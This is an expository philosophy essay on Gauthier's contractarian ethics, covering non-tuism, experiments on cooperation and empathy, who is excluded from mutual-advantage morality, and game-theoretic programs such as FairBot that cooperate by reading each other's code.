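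The example also weakens another of Gauthier's reasons for non-tuism, that including Carol's affection for Bea would count Bea's interests twice. Dimock notes that in such cases the other bargainer gains as much as the favourite, so Bea gets no advantage over Anna.

But Anna gains 0.8 of a sack when Carol's affection counts, so she may object to leaving it out. Dimock says that if the third party pressed such a claim, the other two would do better to exclude her from the bargain. That is a good answer when two people can manage alone, but Bea and Carol produce nothing without Anna.

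Hubin (1991), in *Non-tuism*, thinks Gauthier has to drop the assumption altogether. Gauthier wants to show that real people have reason to keep the terms of the imagined bargain. But real people care about each other, and terms that suit people who don't may give them no reason to comply. Gauthier suggested in 1988 that non-tuism could play a smaller part in his theory, but he called this provisional and hoped that a less radical change would be enough.

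*Rationality and Affectivity* (1988) describes a common defense of the assumption. If even perfectly selfish people have reason to accept morality, affectionate people must have at least as much reason. Ripstein cites Wayne Sumner's reply that personal attachments can make people less willing to comply. Suppose a father could gain 3 by cheating a business partner, but would lose 4 when others stopped trusting him. If he cares only about himself, he keeps his word. Now suppose the cheating would also benefit his daughter by 4, and he values her gains half as much as his own. He then counts the gain as 5 and the loss as 4, so he cheats. Spite can also prevent cooperation, since a racist may refuse a profitable agreement because of who else would profit.

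Hubin accepts that moral rules will then cover fewer cases. If two people's preferences are so opposed that no bargain could benefit both, he thinks a contractarian should say that no moral restrictions hold between them. In his view, the contractarian should not apply the rules the two would have accepted if they had wanted different things.

Dimock's argument gives Carol a good reason to bargain as if she did not care about Bea, but it gives Anna no such reason, and the father may still cheat after the bargaining is over. Non-tuism therefore works better as advice to affectionate people than as a premise in an argument meant to persuade everyone.

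### Hampton on using people

Jean Hampton objected to the opposite assumption, that cooperation is valuable only for what it produces. She argued that people who valued each other only as means would probably fail to keep their agreements, because they would need some natural inclination towards morality to do so. The departing farmer values his neighbour only as a means, for her labour, and has no further use for her once his corn is in.

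Hampton kept a place for self-interest alongside love. In a passage that Dimock quotes, she says that good marriages and friendships should not be centrally concerned with justice, but that neither person should use the other's love or sense of duty to her detriment. Affection can motivate people to keep faith with each other, and asking who benefits helps them notice when one is exploiting the other. This view avoids Sumner's complaint that Gauthier would have to justify marriage by its tax breaks and joint tennis memberships, because it allows people to marry for love, provided that neither takes advantage of the other's love.

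### What people do when helping cannot pay

Experiments can help show whether people have the inclination that Hampton describes. Economists test for it by having strangers deal with each other once, anonymously and for real money. If the players understand the game and believe that nobody will identify them, those with different motives should behave differently.

| Situation | Helps only for a return | Cooperates with cooperators | Cares about the other person |
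|---|---|---|---|
| Others are contributing to a shared fund | Gives nothing | Contributes | May contribute |
| The other person can do nothing in return | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | May give |
| The other person has already defected | Defects | Defects | May still cooperate |

In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens. Every token a player put into a shared fund paid 0.4 of a token to each of the four, so contributing a token left the player 0.6 worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. Each player stated how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to follow her stated schedule, so the answers could affect earnings.

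Half the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did, though usually somewhat less than the others' average. Another 30 per cent were free riders, who contributed nothing regardless of what the others did. About 14 per cent raised their contributions as the others' rose, up to a point, and then lowered them. Fischbacher and Gächter repeated the test with 140 people in 2010 and found 55 per cent conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free riders. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 replications in 2018 and found that roughly three in five people were conditional cooperators and one in five were free riders.

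Conditional cooperators resemble constrained maximisers, but their behaviour did not benefit them here, because the other players could not see what they were like and respond to it. They seem to have brought a habit from ordinary life into the laboratory. They may also be too few for Gauthier's purposes, since strangers judge each other so inaccurately that constraint may benefit people only where the great majority practise it.

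Some of this cooperation may come from confusion. In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play a similar game with computers, which have no welfare to care about. The players divided into the same types, and those who misunderstood how to make the most money tended to cooperate more. So experimenters cannot treat every contribution as a sign of concern for others or for fairness.

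The dictator game is harder to misunderstand. One player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give a stranger, who has no say. In 2011, Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that people gave 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing, and about 17 per cent gave exactly half. Someone who helps only for a return would give nothing, so many people do not fit that description.

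But their giving depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the choice. In a version John List published in 2007, about 71 per cent of players gave something. When he also allowed players to take a dollar from the stranger, only about 35 per cent gave anything. When Todd Cherry and colleagues had players earn the money first and hid their choices even from the experimenters, about 95 per cent kept everything.

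In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave players $10 to divide with a stranger, but let them leave with $9 instead. If they left, the stranger would never learn that there had been a game. In one study, 11 of 40 players took the $9. A selfish player would have done better by keeping all $10, and one who cared about the stranger could have kept $9 and given away $1. These players apparently gave up a dollar to avoid disappointing someone or looking mean.

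Concern for what others expect explains these results better than a steady concern for their welfare does. The economist Lopes similarly attributes behaviour in such experiments to justice norms and indignation.

### Empathy

The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to find out whether people ever help for another person's sake. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women watched a student called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Elaine was an actor on videotape. Batson made half the women feel closer to her by telling them her values and interests were like theirs. He also told half the women they could leave after two of the ten rounds, and the rest that they would have to watch all ten.

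| | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Could leave early | 18% offered to help | 91% offered to help |
| Had to keep watching | 64% offered to help | 82% offered to help |

If people help only to end their own distress at watching, they should leave when they can. Most of the women who saw Elaine as different from themselves left, but nearly all of those who saw her as similar offered to take the shocks for her. Each group had only 11 women, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

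A 2001 experiment by Batson and Nadia Ahmad bears more directly on Gauthier. They had 60 women play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each that her partner had already defected. A constrained maximiser would defect in return. Only 5 per cent of the women who received no message from their partner cooperated. The others read a note about the partner's recent troubles, and 10 per cent of those asked to read it objectively cooperated, compared with 45 per cent of those asked to imagine how the partner felt. Neither repayment nor fair exchange explains why a woman would cooperate with a partner who had already defected.

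In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues offered a different explanation of the link between empathy and helping. In their studies, empathy no longer predicted helping once they controlled for "oneness", the degree to which people saw the other person as part of themselves. If Cialdini is right, the women may not have been acting purely for someone else. But they still were not helping to be repaid, so his explanation gives little support to the view that altruism is a profitable strategy.

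### How choosing partners could favour fairness

Even if people care about others for their own sake, something must explain why they do. In 2013 Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber proposed that fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with. Suppose two equally able people gather 10 baskets of food, and one of them is chosen at random to divide it. If the other leaves, she can find a new partner and has an equal chance of dividing the food next time, so she can expect 5 baskets on average. If finding a partner takes effort worth 1 basket, she has no reason to accept less than 4 now. As partners become easier to find, the least she will accept approaches 5.

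People who take too much lose their partners, while those who take too little get less than they could have had with someone else. Someone who gathers twice as much as her partner can also expect twice as much from working with others like herself, so shares come to match contributions. Natural selection can therefore produce much the same terms as a fair bargain without anyone bargaining. The argument depends on people being able to leave, because someone with no other partners available may have to accept almost any share.

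This account explains why a motive spread, not what the motive aims at. People like sugar because their ancestors needed energy, but a child who wants a sweet is not trying to avoid starvation. Similarly, a liking for fairness may have spread because fair people attracted partners, but a person who has it simply wants to be fair. Baumard and his colleagues argue that selection would favour a genuine motive over constant calculation. Someone who cheats whenever it seems safe will sometimes misjudge the risk, and may lose more in reputation than she gains.

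*Rationality and Affectivity* makes the related suggestion that a population of people with no concern for each other would be unstable, because if an altruist appeared among them, altruism would spread, at least up to a point.

Experiments support parts of this account. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer found in 2007 that people were more generous when an observer could choose them as a partner for a later game, and observers tended to choose the more generous player. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues let players decide whether to check how much helping would cost before agreeing to help. Players were more willing to help without checking when others could see how they decided, and others trusted them more for it. A person who cares about others has less need to check, so her concern can benefit her even if that benefit is not why she helps.

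This comes close to Gauthier's claim that a cooperative disposition benefits the person who has it, except that nobody has to choose the disposition. The departing farmer's ancestors may have gained by being fair, but that does not benefit him, and he still does better by leaving if he lacks the motive they passed on to others.

### Moral judgement as imagined bargaining

Evolution could have given people fair instincts without giving them any idea of a bargain. In *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024), Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that bargaining also helps explain how people reason about right and wrong. They use "contractualism" for both the Kantian and the Hobbesian traditions. In their theory, everyone affected by a conflict would ideally negotiate a settlement, but people rarely have the time, so they use shortcuts.

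One shortcut to agreement is to imagine the negotiation. A hungry office worker can ask himself whether a colleague would let him have one of the granola bars she keeps in her desk. Another is to settle on a general rule, such as queuing for coffee, so that customers don't have to argue over every cup. People can also agree, usually without saying so, on how much weight to give each other's welfare. Levine and colleagues suggest that anger is often a demand for more weight and remorse a way of granting it.

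The theory makes different predictions from utilitarianism. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but leaves the first with nothing. Nash's bargaining solution gives them five tokens each, worth $5 and $10. Levine and colleagues think most people would find this split fairer.

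In one experiment, participants considered a man who could earn a large sum by painting his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. They judged the painting more acceptable if he gave the neighbour a large enough share of the money. A model of what the neighbour would have agreed to predicted their judgements better than models based on fixed rules or total welfare. This supports the theory in a case where consent is the obvious question, but many moral problems are less like a deal.

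Levine and colleagues suggest that how much a person cares about different people's welfare reflects how beneficial each relationship is and how easily the other person could find a better one. Much everyday kindness would then be cooperation whose benefits people no longer calculate. A shopkeeper who is polite to regular customers may treat a passing tourist the same way out of habit, although he will never see her again. He may also gain a reputation for kindness.

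But people don't always approve of what bargaining produces. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a worker with no better option may accept terrible pay, and that many people will think this wrong even though both sides gain. They suggest that people may be applying rules they would accept across many situations, including some where they would be the weaker side.

Cambridge University Press published 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026. In one of them, *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that the theory conflates contractarianism with contractualism. They argue that nobody can explain moral judgements about unequal parties without standards of fairness and justification that go beyond strategic self-interest. The example of the exploited worker supports their argument. If people imagine a bargain in which he cannot threaten to leave,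 they should approve of his wages. If they instead ignore his weak bargaining position, they are already using a standard of fairness, and the theory has to explain where it came from.

Another commentary argues that the theory starts too late, because people have to identify reliable partners before they can make a useful contract. This brings back partner choice and suggests that people judge character as well as the terms of the contract. A further objection is that people could use the same mental shortcuts to pursue other moral aims, such as doing the most good overall. If so, evidence that people use shortcuts does not show that they are trying to approximate a bargain. Only cases where the aims lead to different judgements, such as the painted house, can help decide between them.

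Altruism towards people who can offer nothing is even harder to explain as a remembered or imagined bargain. The women in Batson and Ahmad's study might have been extending a habit of kindness too far, as the shopkeeper does. But all of them faced a partner who had defected, and those who had imagined the partner's feelings were much more likely to cooperate than those who had read the same kind of note objectively. Levine and colleagues do not claim that their theory covers every moral commitment. They think natural selection explains parents' commitment to their children better than any agreement could, since infants have very little bargaining power.

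## Who is left out of an agreement for mutual advantage

Infants cannot repay the people who feed them or retaliate against those who don't. The same is true of many animals, some severely disabled people and everyone born after we die. If moral duties rest on mutual gain, nobody has a reason to make an agreement with them, and so nobody owes them anything. Many critics think this is reason enough to reject contractarianism.

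Another version of the objection is that infants and animals can't sign contracts. Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, rejects this version because nobody signs the imagined contract, and we can ask what a comatose patient would agree to if she could. He thinks the exclusion comes from what he calls the power condition. People gain by restraining themselves towards another being only if it can do something they want to prevent, or offer something they can't get as easily without its cooperation. It must also be able to adjust its behaviour to theirs. A swarm of locusts can ruin a farmer, but she gains nothing by treating locusts well, because they will eat her crop either way.

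The leading contractarians accept that their theory leaves some out. In the *Morals by Agreement* chapter "Persons, Peoples, Generations", Gauthier writes that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Narveson agrees about animals, arguing that people generally gain nothing by promising not to kill or use them, and that most animals could not keep a bargain anyway. Hobbes thought a lion might be stronger than one man, but that people acting together were stronger than any beast. He also held that mothers in the state of nature were free to abandon their newborn children.

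Children are the easiest excluded group to protect under the agreement, because adults care about them. In 1967 the philosopher G. R. Grice argued that children under ten have too little bargaining power to hold fundamental rights of their own, but that the adults making the agreement would insist on rules to protect them. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer replied that only interests shared by every party can shape the agreement. Everyone needs a next generation to take over the work, but meeting that need doesn't require a ban on killing that protects every child.

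Eggers thinks Stemmer is wrong about bargaining. If one neighbour wants cherries and the other wants pears, they can trade without sharing an interest in either. Similarly, a parent can offer a childless man something he wants in return for leaving her children alone. Eggers concludes that the harshest exclusions come from assuming that bargainers care only about themselves, and that a contractarian could drop this assumption. But anyone who cannot bargain would then depend for protection on somebody who can.

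### Disabled people and the price of insurance

Many disabled people could contribute a great deal if others stopped excluding them. Becker (2005), in *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability*, argues that everyone stands to gain when someone becomes able to contribute, so contractarians should support rehabilitation and accessible workplaces. If a ramp costs 5 sacks of grain and the bookkeeper who uses it does work worth 12, she and her employer can both be better off.

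*Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis 2005) describes American sheltered workshops, which employed disabled people separately (blind workers made brooms, for example) and usually paid them much less. It cites data showing that people with cognitive impairments earned about four times as much in ordinary jobs as similarly disabled people did in the workshops. Employers may have hired the most productive applicants, but a gap that large suggests the workshops wasted a lot of ability.

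This argument fails when accommodating someone takes more resources than she will ever contribute. For people in that position, Becker proposes insurance. Anyone might have a stroke or a bad fall, so healthy people have a selfish reason to pay into a scheme that guarantees decent care to whoever needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the scheme works only if everyone agrees to pay the same premium without knowing their own condition, and real people know a good deal about theirs.

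Suppose a village has 100 adults, and full-time care costs 20 sacks a year. Ninety-eight of them have a 1 in 100 chance of needing care next year. Another has a 1 in 2 chance because of a hereditary illness in her family. The last has been severely disabled since birth and is certain to need care. The expected cost of cover is 0.2 of a sack for each of the 98, 10 sacks for the woman at risk, and 20 for the disabled villager. *Genetics, Insurance, and Social Justice* explains that members of a mutual insurance scheme pay according to the best estimate of the risk they bring to it. The disabled villager has no harvest, so she can't pay 20 sacks and gets no cover.

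If the other 99 shared the whole cost equally, each would pay about half a sack. The 98 who need less care would then pay 0.3 of a sack more than their own cover costs and get nothing in return for the extra. They would do better to start a separate scheme, which would leave the two people who most need care with an expected bill of 30 sacks between them. A contractualist can defend the equal premium by saying that nobody could reasonably reject it, but a contractarian has to show the 98 that they gain from it.

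Insurance sold to couples before they have children would cover many people who are disabled from birth. Most couples don't know whether they will have a disabled child, and many would pay a small premium to make sure that such a child had care. Silvers and Francis report that Becker expects rational bargainers to provide for disability in the people they love as well as in themselves. The insurance would not cover children whose parents never bought it, and it works less well the more parents can learn about their risks from a genetic test.

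### Trust as a contribution

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum sees a more basic problem than the price of insurance. She thinks contract theorists wrongly assume that the people who choose the principles of justice are the same people the principles protect. She considers letting trustees bargain for those who can't, but rejects the idea because the trustees would also be bargaining for themselves. She would instead guarantee everyone a minimum level of basic capabilities, whatever they contribute.

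Her criticism also applies to Rawls, whose parties choose principles for people able to cooperate fully over a complete life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) likewise describes disability as a challenge to both contractarian and contractualist theories.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability, points out that carers lose too. A mother who spends her days feeding and washing her daughter can do less work for anyone else, and nobody would believe her if she threatened to walk away. She therefore has much less to bargain with than an equally capable neighbour who has no children.

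Silvers and Francis want to keep the social contract but compare making it to building trust instead of bargaining. People who distrust each other can cooperate only by negotiating and enforcing rules, which takes a lot of resources, so anyone who helps trust to grow is contributing something valuable. Trusting takes no skill in argument, and Silvers and Francis think almost everyone can do it, including Sesha, though not people in deep comas.

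Dependent people also have a special role in showing who can be trusted. When others see a man keep faith with someone who can neither reward nor punish him, they learn that he will probably keep faith with them. Gauthier's constrained maximisers need this information. A man who pays his suppliers on time may only be protecting his reputation, so his treatment of a helpless person in private would be better evidence of whether he can be trusted.

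But the argument protects disabled people only where others are watching and draw that conclusion. If a whole village thinks it normal to neglect disabled people, a man's business partners learn nothing from his neglect about how he will treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the proposal assumes people who learn to cooperate lose the inclination to cheat, which many critics doubt.

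Silvers and Francis admit that people who trust each other may seem more likely to accept bad terms than people who bargain hard. They answer that exploitation destroys the trust that the arrangement needs. For example, the treatment of the blind broom-makers gave disabled people less reason to trust the labour system. This answer is weaker for someone who cannot tell that others are exploiting her, or who has nobody else to turn to when she stops trusting them.

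### Animals that somebody cares about

A few animals may meet the power condition by themselves. Eggers gives the example of a horse, which behaves differently towards people who treat it well. Its owner may want its affection, which she can't get by force. But a farmer can take eggs from a caged hen whether or not the hen trusts him, and someone who doesn't like horses loses nothing by going without a horse's affection.

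Andrew Cohen proposes that contractors could protect animals by making agreements about them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises that his dog Rosko has moral standing. If she accepts and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Cohen claims in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016) that contractarianism can give many animals enough standing to require decent treatment, although some beings may have more standing than others.

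Jane will agree to remove her traps only if Bob makes it worth more to her than keeping them. Suppose she gains 2 by setting traps on her land, and Bob would pay up to 5 to keep his dog Rosko safe from them. If he gives her 3 to remove the traps, both are better off. The next valley has wild foxes but no dogs, and Bob would pay at most 1 to keep the foxes safe, which is too little to get the traps there removed.

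Julia Tanner objects that protection of this kind depends on what the contractors happen to care about. They might protect only some species, and only when doing so doesn't conflict with their other interests. Bob could also lose interest in Rosko and release Jane from her promise, which makes it hard to believe that she ever owed the dog anything. The objection also applies to people, since a severely disabled man with no family or friends is in the same position as the foxes.

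Cohen's proposal also requires bargainers to take their affections into account, which Gauthier's assumption of non-tuism forbids. Bob gives up something else to secure Rosko's safety, much as Carol lost grain when her affection for Bea counted in the bargain. When many people each care a little, as they may about caged hens, each would rather let the others make the concessions.

### People who do not exist yet

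People who live after we die can neither help nor harm us. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, observes that contractarianism therefore seems to recommend using up resources whenever doing so benefits us. Gauthier, however, argues that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Each person deals with older and younger people. The old rely on the young for work and care, and the young will later rely on people younger than themselves, so a chain of cooperation connects people who never meet.

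The chain works for damage that comes soon. If today's landowners farm in a way that will ruin the soil in 30 years, today's twenty-year-olds will depend on that soil at fifty. They can refuse to support their elders unless the elders stop. The chain may even work for somewhat later damage, because a young farmer who plans to sell her land in old age has to consider what a younger buyer will pay.

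Suppose a town buries poisonous waste in containers that will leak into the groundwater after 120 years. Everyone alive today, including newborns, will almost certainly be dead by then. Burying the waste is the cheapest solution for old and young alike, so nobody in the town has a self-interested reason to object, and the victims of the leak will have nobody left to punish.

Land prices could in principle give each owner a reason to prevent a distant disaster, since each would expect to sell to someone closer to it. But a loss that far away has little effect on today's price. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss of 100 sacks in 120 years counts as about 3 sacks today. And nobody sells the atmosphere to the next generation, so damage to it may not affect any price. Gauthier's chain gives people a reason to avoid harming those whose help they will need, and perhaps the next generation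 or two, but very little reason to avoid a harm that stays hidden for a century.

Sauvé (1995), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, points out that Gauthier judges a society's development by its wealth, opportunities, lifespan and population density, but not by whether it can sustain its standard of living. He argues that generations face a prisoner's dilemma that constrained maximisation cannot solve. Every generation after the first would do better if all generations conserved resources than if none did, but each inherits whatever its predecessors left, whether or not it conserves. In the usual dilemma, one prisoner can gain by being disposed to keep silent because the other's choice depends on what he expects the first to do, but our disposition to conserve cannot influence ancestors who have already made their choices.

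Most people would still think it wrong to bury the waste. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, a 2026 commentary on Levine and colleagues' bargaining theory of moral judgement, Lloyd argues that they understate how many ordinary moral judgements like this one their theory cannot easily explain, including those about animals and future generations. He also thinks they underrate how much rival theories, based on duties or on consequences, can explain.

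This seems right about cruelty to a stray cat. People who condemn it may object to the cat's suffering without imagining what the cat would negotiate. Levine and colleagues could reply that people imagine the cat, or a great-grandchild, as if it could speak for itself. But neither has any bargaining power, so mutual advantage doesn't explain why people would do this.

Lloyd's point is weaker against Gauthier, who was describing what rational people would agree to and expected parts of ordinary morality to fail that test. Gauthier can say that concern for stray cats and distant descendants comes from sympathy and is admirable but not a duty. Someone who is sure that burying the waste would wrong its victims will see this answer as a reason to reject his theory.

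### Adults whom a dominant group shuts out

Women and members of racial minorities can work, trade and fight back, yet dominant groups have often made the rules without them. Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* describes an implicit pact among men to rule women, and Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997) describes a pact among white people that was sometimes explicit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both pacts have moral, political and epistemological terms. Members of the dominant group value their own lives more highly, keep effective political power from everyone else, and see themselves as intellectually superior. This belief in their own superiority helps the pact survive, because people who think others incapable of skilled work won't notice what they lose by excluding them.

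Contractarians answer that such pacts are irrational. The excluded people can contribute and reciprocate, so leaving them out wastes gains from cooperation. This is a good reply to an employer who turns away the best applicant because she is black. Whether the reply works against someone who profits from domination depends on how much he would get under fair terms.

Suppose a landowner forces a woman to work for him. She produces 10 sacks of food and eats 3, and guarding her uses up 2, so he keeps 5. If she worked with him willingly, they would produce 16. She could produce 8 alone, and he would produce nothing without her.

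| | She gets | He gets | Cost of guarding her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Free labour, with the gain from cooperating split equally | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Free labour, if she buys her freedom | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Forced labour wastes half of what the landowner and the woman he enslaves could have had, but he still prefers it to fair terms. He would change his mind only if guarding her cost more than 3 sacks. Because of this waste, some other deal would always benefit them both, such as the one in which she buys her freedom for 9 sacks. But she pays that much only because he has the power to enslave her. Gauthier's proviso would rule out starting the bargaining from that power, but this helps her only if the landowner has some reason to accept the proviso.

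The contractarian answer can also fail when the people who maintain the pact are not the people it harms. If white bricklayers keep black bricklayers out of the trade, householders pay more and builders put up fewer houses, but the white bricklayers earn higher wages. Some people also want to be superior for its own sake. Gauthier and Rawls treat envy and spite as irrational because these feelings prevent cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they are common, so a theory that sets them aside applies to fewer people.

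Pateman and Mills disagree about whether contract theory is worth saving. Pateman thinks it permits domination by its nature, and she extends her criticism to what she calls the settler contract, under which colonists took native peoples' land. Mills thinks theorists can still use the idea if they start from existing injustice and ask how people should end it. But he assumes that everyone is morally equal, which makes his theory contractualist rather than contractarian.

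### Hampton's test for close relationships

Other feminists have used the idea of a contract to criticise exploitation at home. In *Feminist Contractarianism* (1993), Jean Hampton proposed a test for any relationship between adults. The partners ask whether each could accept how they divide the burdens and benefits if they had to agree on it freely, with full information, and out of self-interest alone. They don't count burdens or benefits that come from love or duty.

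Suppose Maria and Tom both work full time, but she does 25 hours of housework a week and he does 5. Maria says she doesn't mind, because she loves him. To apply Hampton's test, she sets that love aside and considers whether she would accept the same arrangement with a flatmate. If she wouldn't, Tom is taking advantage of her affection, and she can insist that he do more without loving him any less.

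Ruth Sample has argued that Hobbesian contractarians can criticise exploitation of this kind without assuming, as contractualists must, that people have intrinsic value. But the result depends on what Maria could do instead. If she would lose her home and her right to stay in the country by leaving Tom, she might accept the 25 hours out of pure self-interest. Hampton could say that such an agreement is not free, but then she needs a standard of freedom that rules out more than violence. She supported the test with the Kantian idea that each person has a worth that others must respect. With that addition, the arrangement fails the test, but the test no longer rests on mutual advantage alone.

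The test is also awkward for the relationship Kittay describes. A mother who looks after a severely disabled daughter gives far more than she gets back, yet the daughter isn't exploiting her, and a test of self-interest gives the daughter no claim to care. The test is more useful for judging the other adults. A father who leaves all the feeding and washing to the mother because he knows she loves their daughter too much to stop is taking advantage of that love.

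## Artificial agents that keep agreements

Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements works only if agents can recognise each other's dispositions, and people are poor at this with strangers. Computer programs may do better, because one program can read another's instructions before it acts. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) tested Gauthier's argument by entering simple programs in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The moral programs did better than the amoral ones, but Danielson argued that Gauthier had picked the wrong moral agent.

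### The reciprocal cooperator

A constrained maximiser cooperates with any agent it expects to cooperate, including one that cooperates unconditionally. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, by contrast, cooperates only with agents that will cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it defects. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators, since it has nothing to gain by cooperating with them.

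Suppose four kinds of agent can read each other perfectly, and each meets all four kinds equally often. With Jack and Zack's payoffs, the agent in each row gets:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
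| Constrained maximiser | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The reciprocal cooperator does better than the constrained maximiser only because it exploits unconditional cooperators. If there are none, the two do equally well. But constrained maximisers let unconditional cooperators do as well as they do, so unconditional cooperators can become common, and defectors can then exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by putting unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage.

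Danielson's chapter title "A Moral Monster?" is a fair question about the reciprocal cooperator, which treats trusting agents badly because they are trusting. Yet if moral rules bind an agent only when it gains by keeping them, it has no reason to cooperate with someone who would cooperate anyway. Danielson's agent follows that principle more strictly than Gauthier's does, so anyone who finds Danielson's agent repellent has a reason to doubt the principle.

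In *Tractable Contractarianism* (2001), a thesis supervised by Narveson, Tucker contrasts Danielson's approach with contractarianism proper and argues that that approach cannot compellingly justify morality. A tournament shows only which programs succeed against a particular set of opponents, so it gives Hume's departing farmer no reason to help his neighbour once his own corn is harvested.

The argument for being disposed to keep agreements is more useful to someone choosing a program to act for her. Parfit objected that a disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is irrational. The farmer faces that objection when his turn comes to help his neighbour, but the person choosing a program does not. If other programs will cooperate only with one that keeps agreements, she does better by sending one that does, and it will not reconsider when its turn comes.

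### Cooperating with a copy

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. Suppose Jack and Zack both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The programs match, so both cooperate and each man gets a payoff of 2/3. If Zack submits anything else, Jack's program defects and Zack gets at most 1/3, so neither man can gain by changing only his own program. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

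The players don't need future dealings or a sovereign to keep their agreements. They also fully meet Gauthier's condition on recognising each other, because they never mistake a cheat for a cooperator.

But the programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to work out in advance which ones to trust.

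Another approach is for each program to run the other and copy what it does. If both do this, Jack's program runs Zack's, which runs Jack's, and so on forever. To prevent this, each program can cooperate immediately at random, say 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise run the other and copy it. The chain then ends after about 20 steps on average, always in cooperation. However, such a program also cooperates with an unconditional defector 5 per cent of the time.

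### Cooperating by proof

Barasz and colleagues use logic instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Suppose Jack and Zack each submit a version of FairBot, and the two versions were written by different programmers in different languages.

It looks as if the programs should get stuck. Jack's needs a proof that Zack's will cooperate, which depends on whether Zack's can find a proof that Jack's will. The argument that they do cooperate has four steps:

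1. Zack's code shows that if there is a proof that Jack's program cooperates, Zack's program will cooperate. Jack's code shows the reverse.
2. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of S would also prove that each one cooperates, so by step 1 both would cooperate. It is therefore provable that if S has a proof, S is true.
3. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a standard system of arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can prove S.
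4. So S has a proof. If the programs search for long enough, both find it and cooperate.

Step 3 is the surprising one. By Löb's theorem, even a sound system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

FairBot is also safe from exploitation, as long as its logic proves only true statements. If Zack submits a program that defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, so Jack's program defects too. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a proof-based program can also form a cooperative equilibrium with a different kind of program, one that copies its opponent with a random element.

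Like a constrained maximiser, FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's agent does. To defend this exploitation, they point out that nobody with a cold feels obliged to spread the virus in return for its not making them sicker. But a trusting person has interests that a virus lacks, so the comparison does not justify exploiting such a person.

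Programs that read each other's code can solve Gauthier's compliance problem, but they still face his bargaining problem because the terms of cooperation remain open. Jack could submit a program that cooperates only on terms that favour him, such as the lottery that gives him 3/4 and Zack 1/2. If Zack knows this, he does better to submit a program that accepts those terms than to refuse and get 1/3. Zack could do the same to Jack. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs do not resolve such conflicts.

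### When programs see only part of each other

Gauthier assumed translucency rather than full transparency. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied this middle ground with eight programs, including a version of FairBot. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. It cooperated if it was sufficiently likely to be facing a program it would cooperate with. The researchers then simulated populations in which successful programs spread.

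When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of only 0.5 needed much less information, 7 or 14 per cent depending on the kind, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

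This supports Gauthier's claim that cooperation can be worthwhile even when agents cannot read each other perfectly. The exact thresholds matter less, since they depend on the choice of programs and on an unsettled question about the length of certain proofs.

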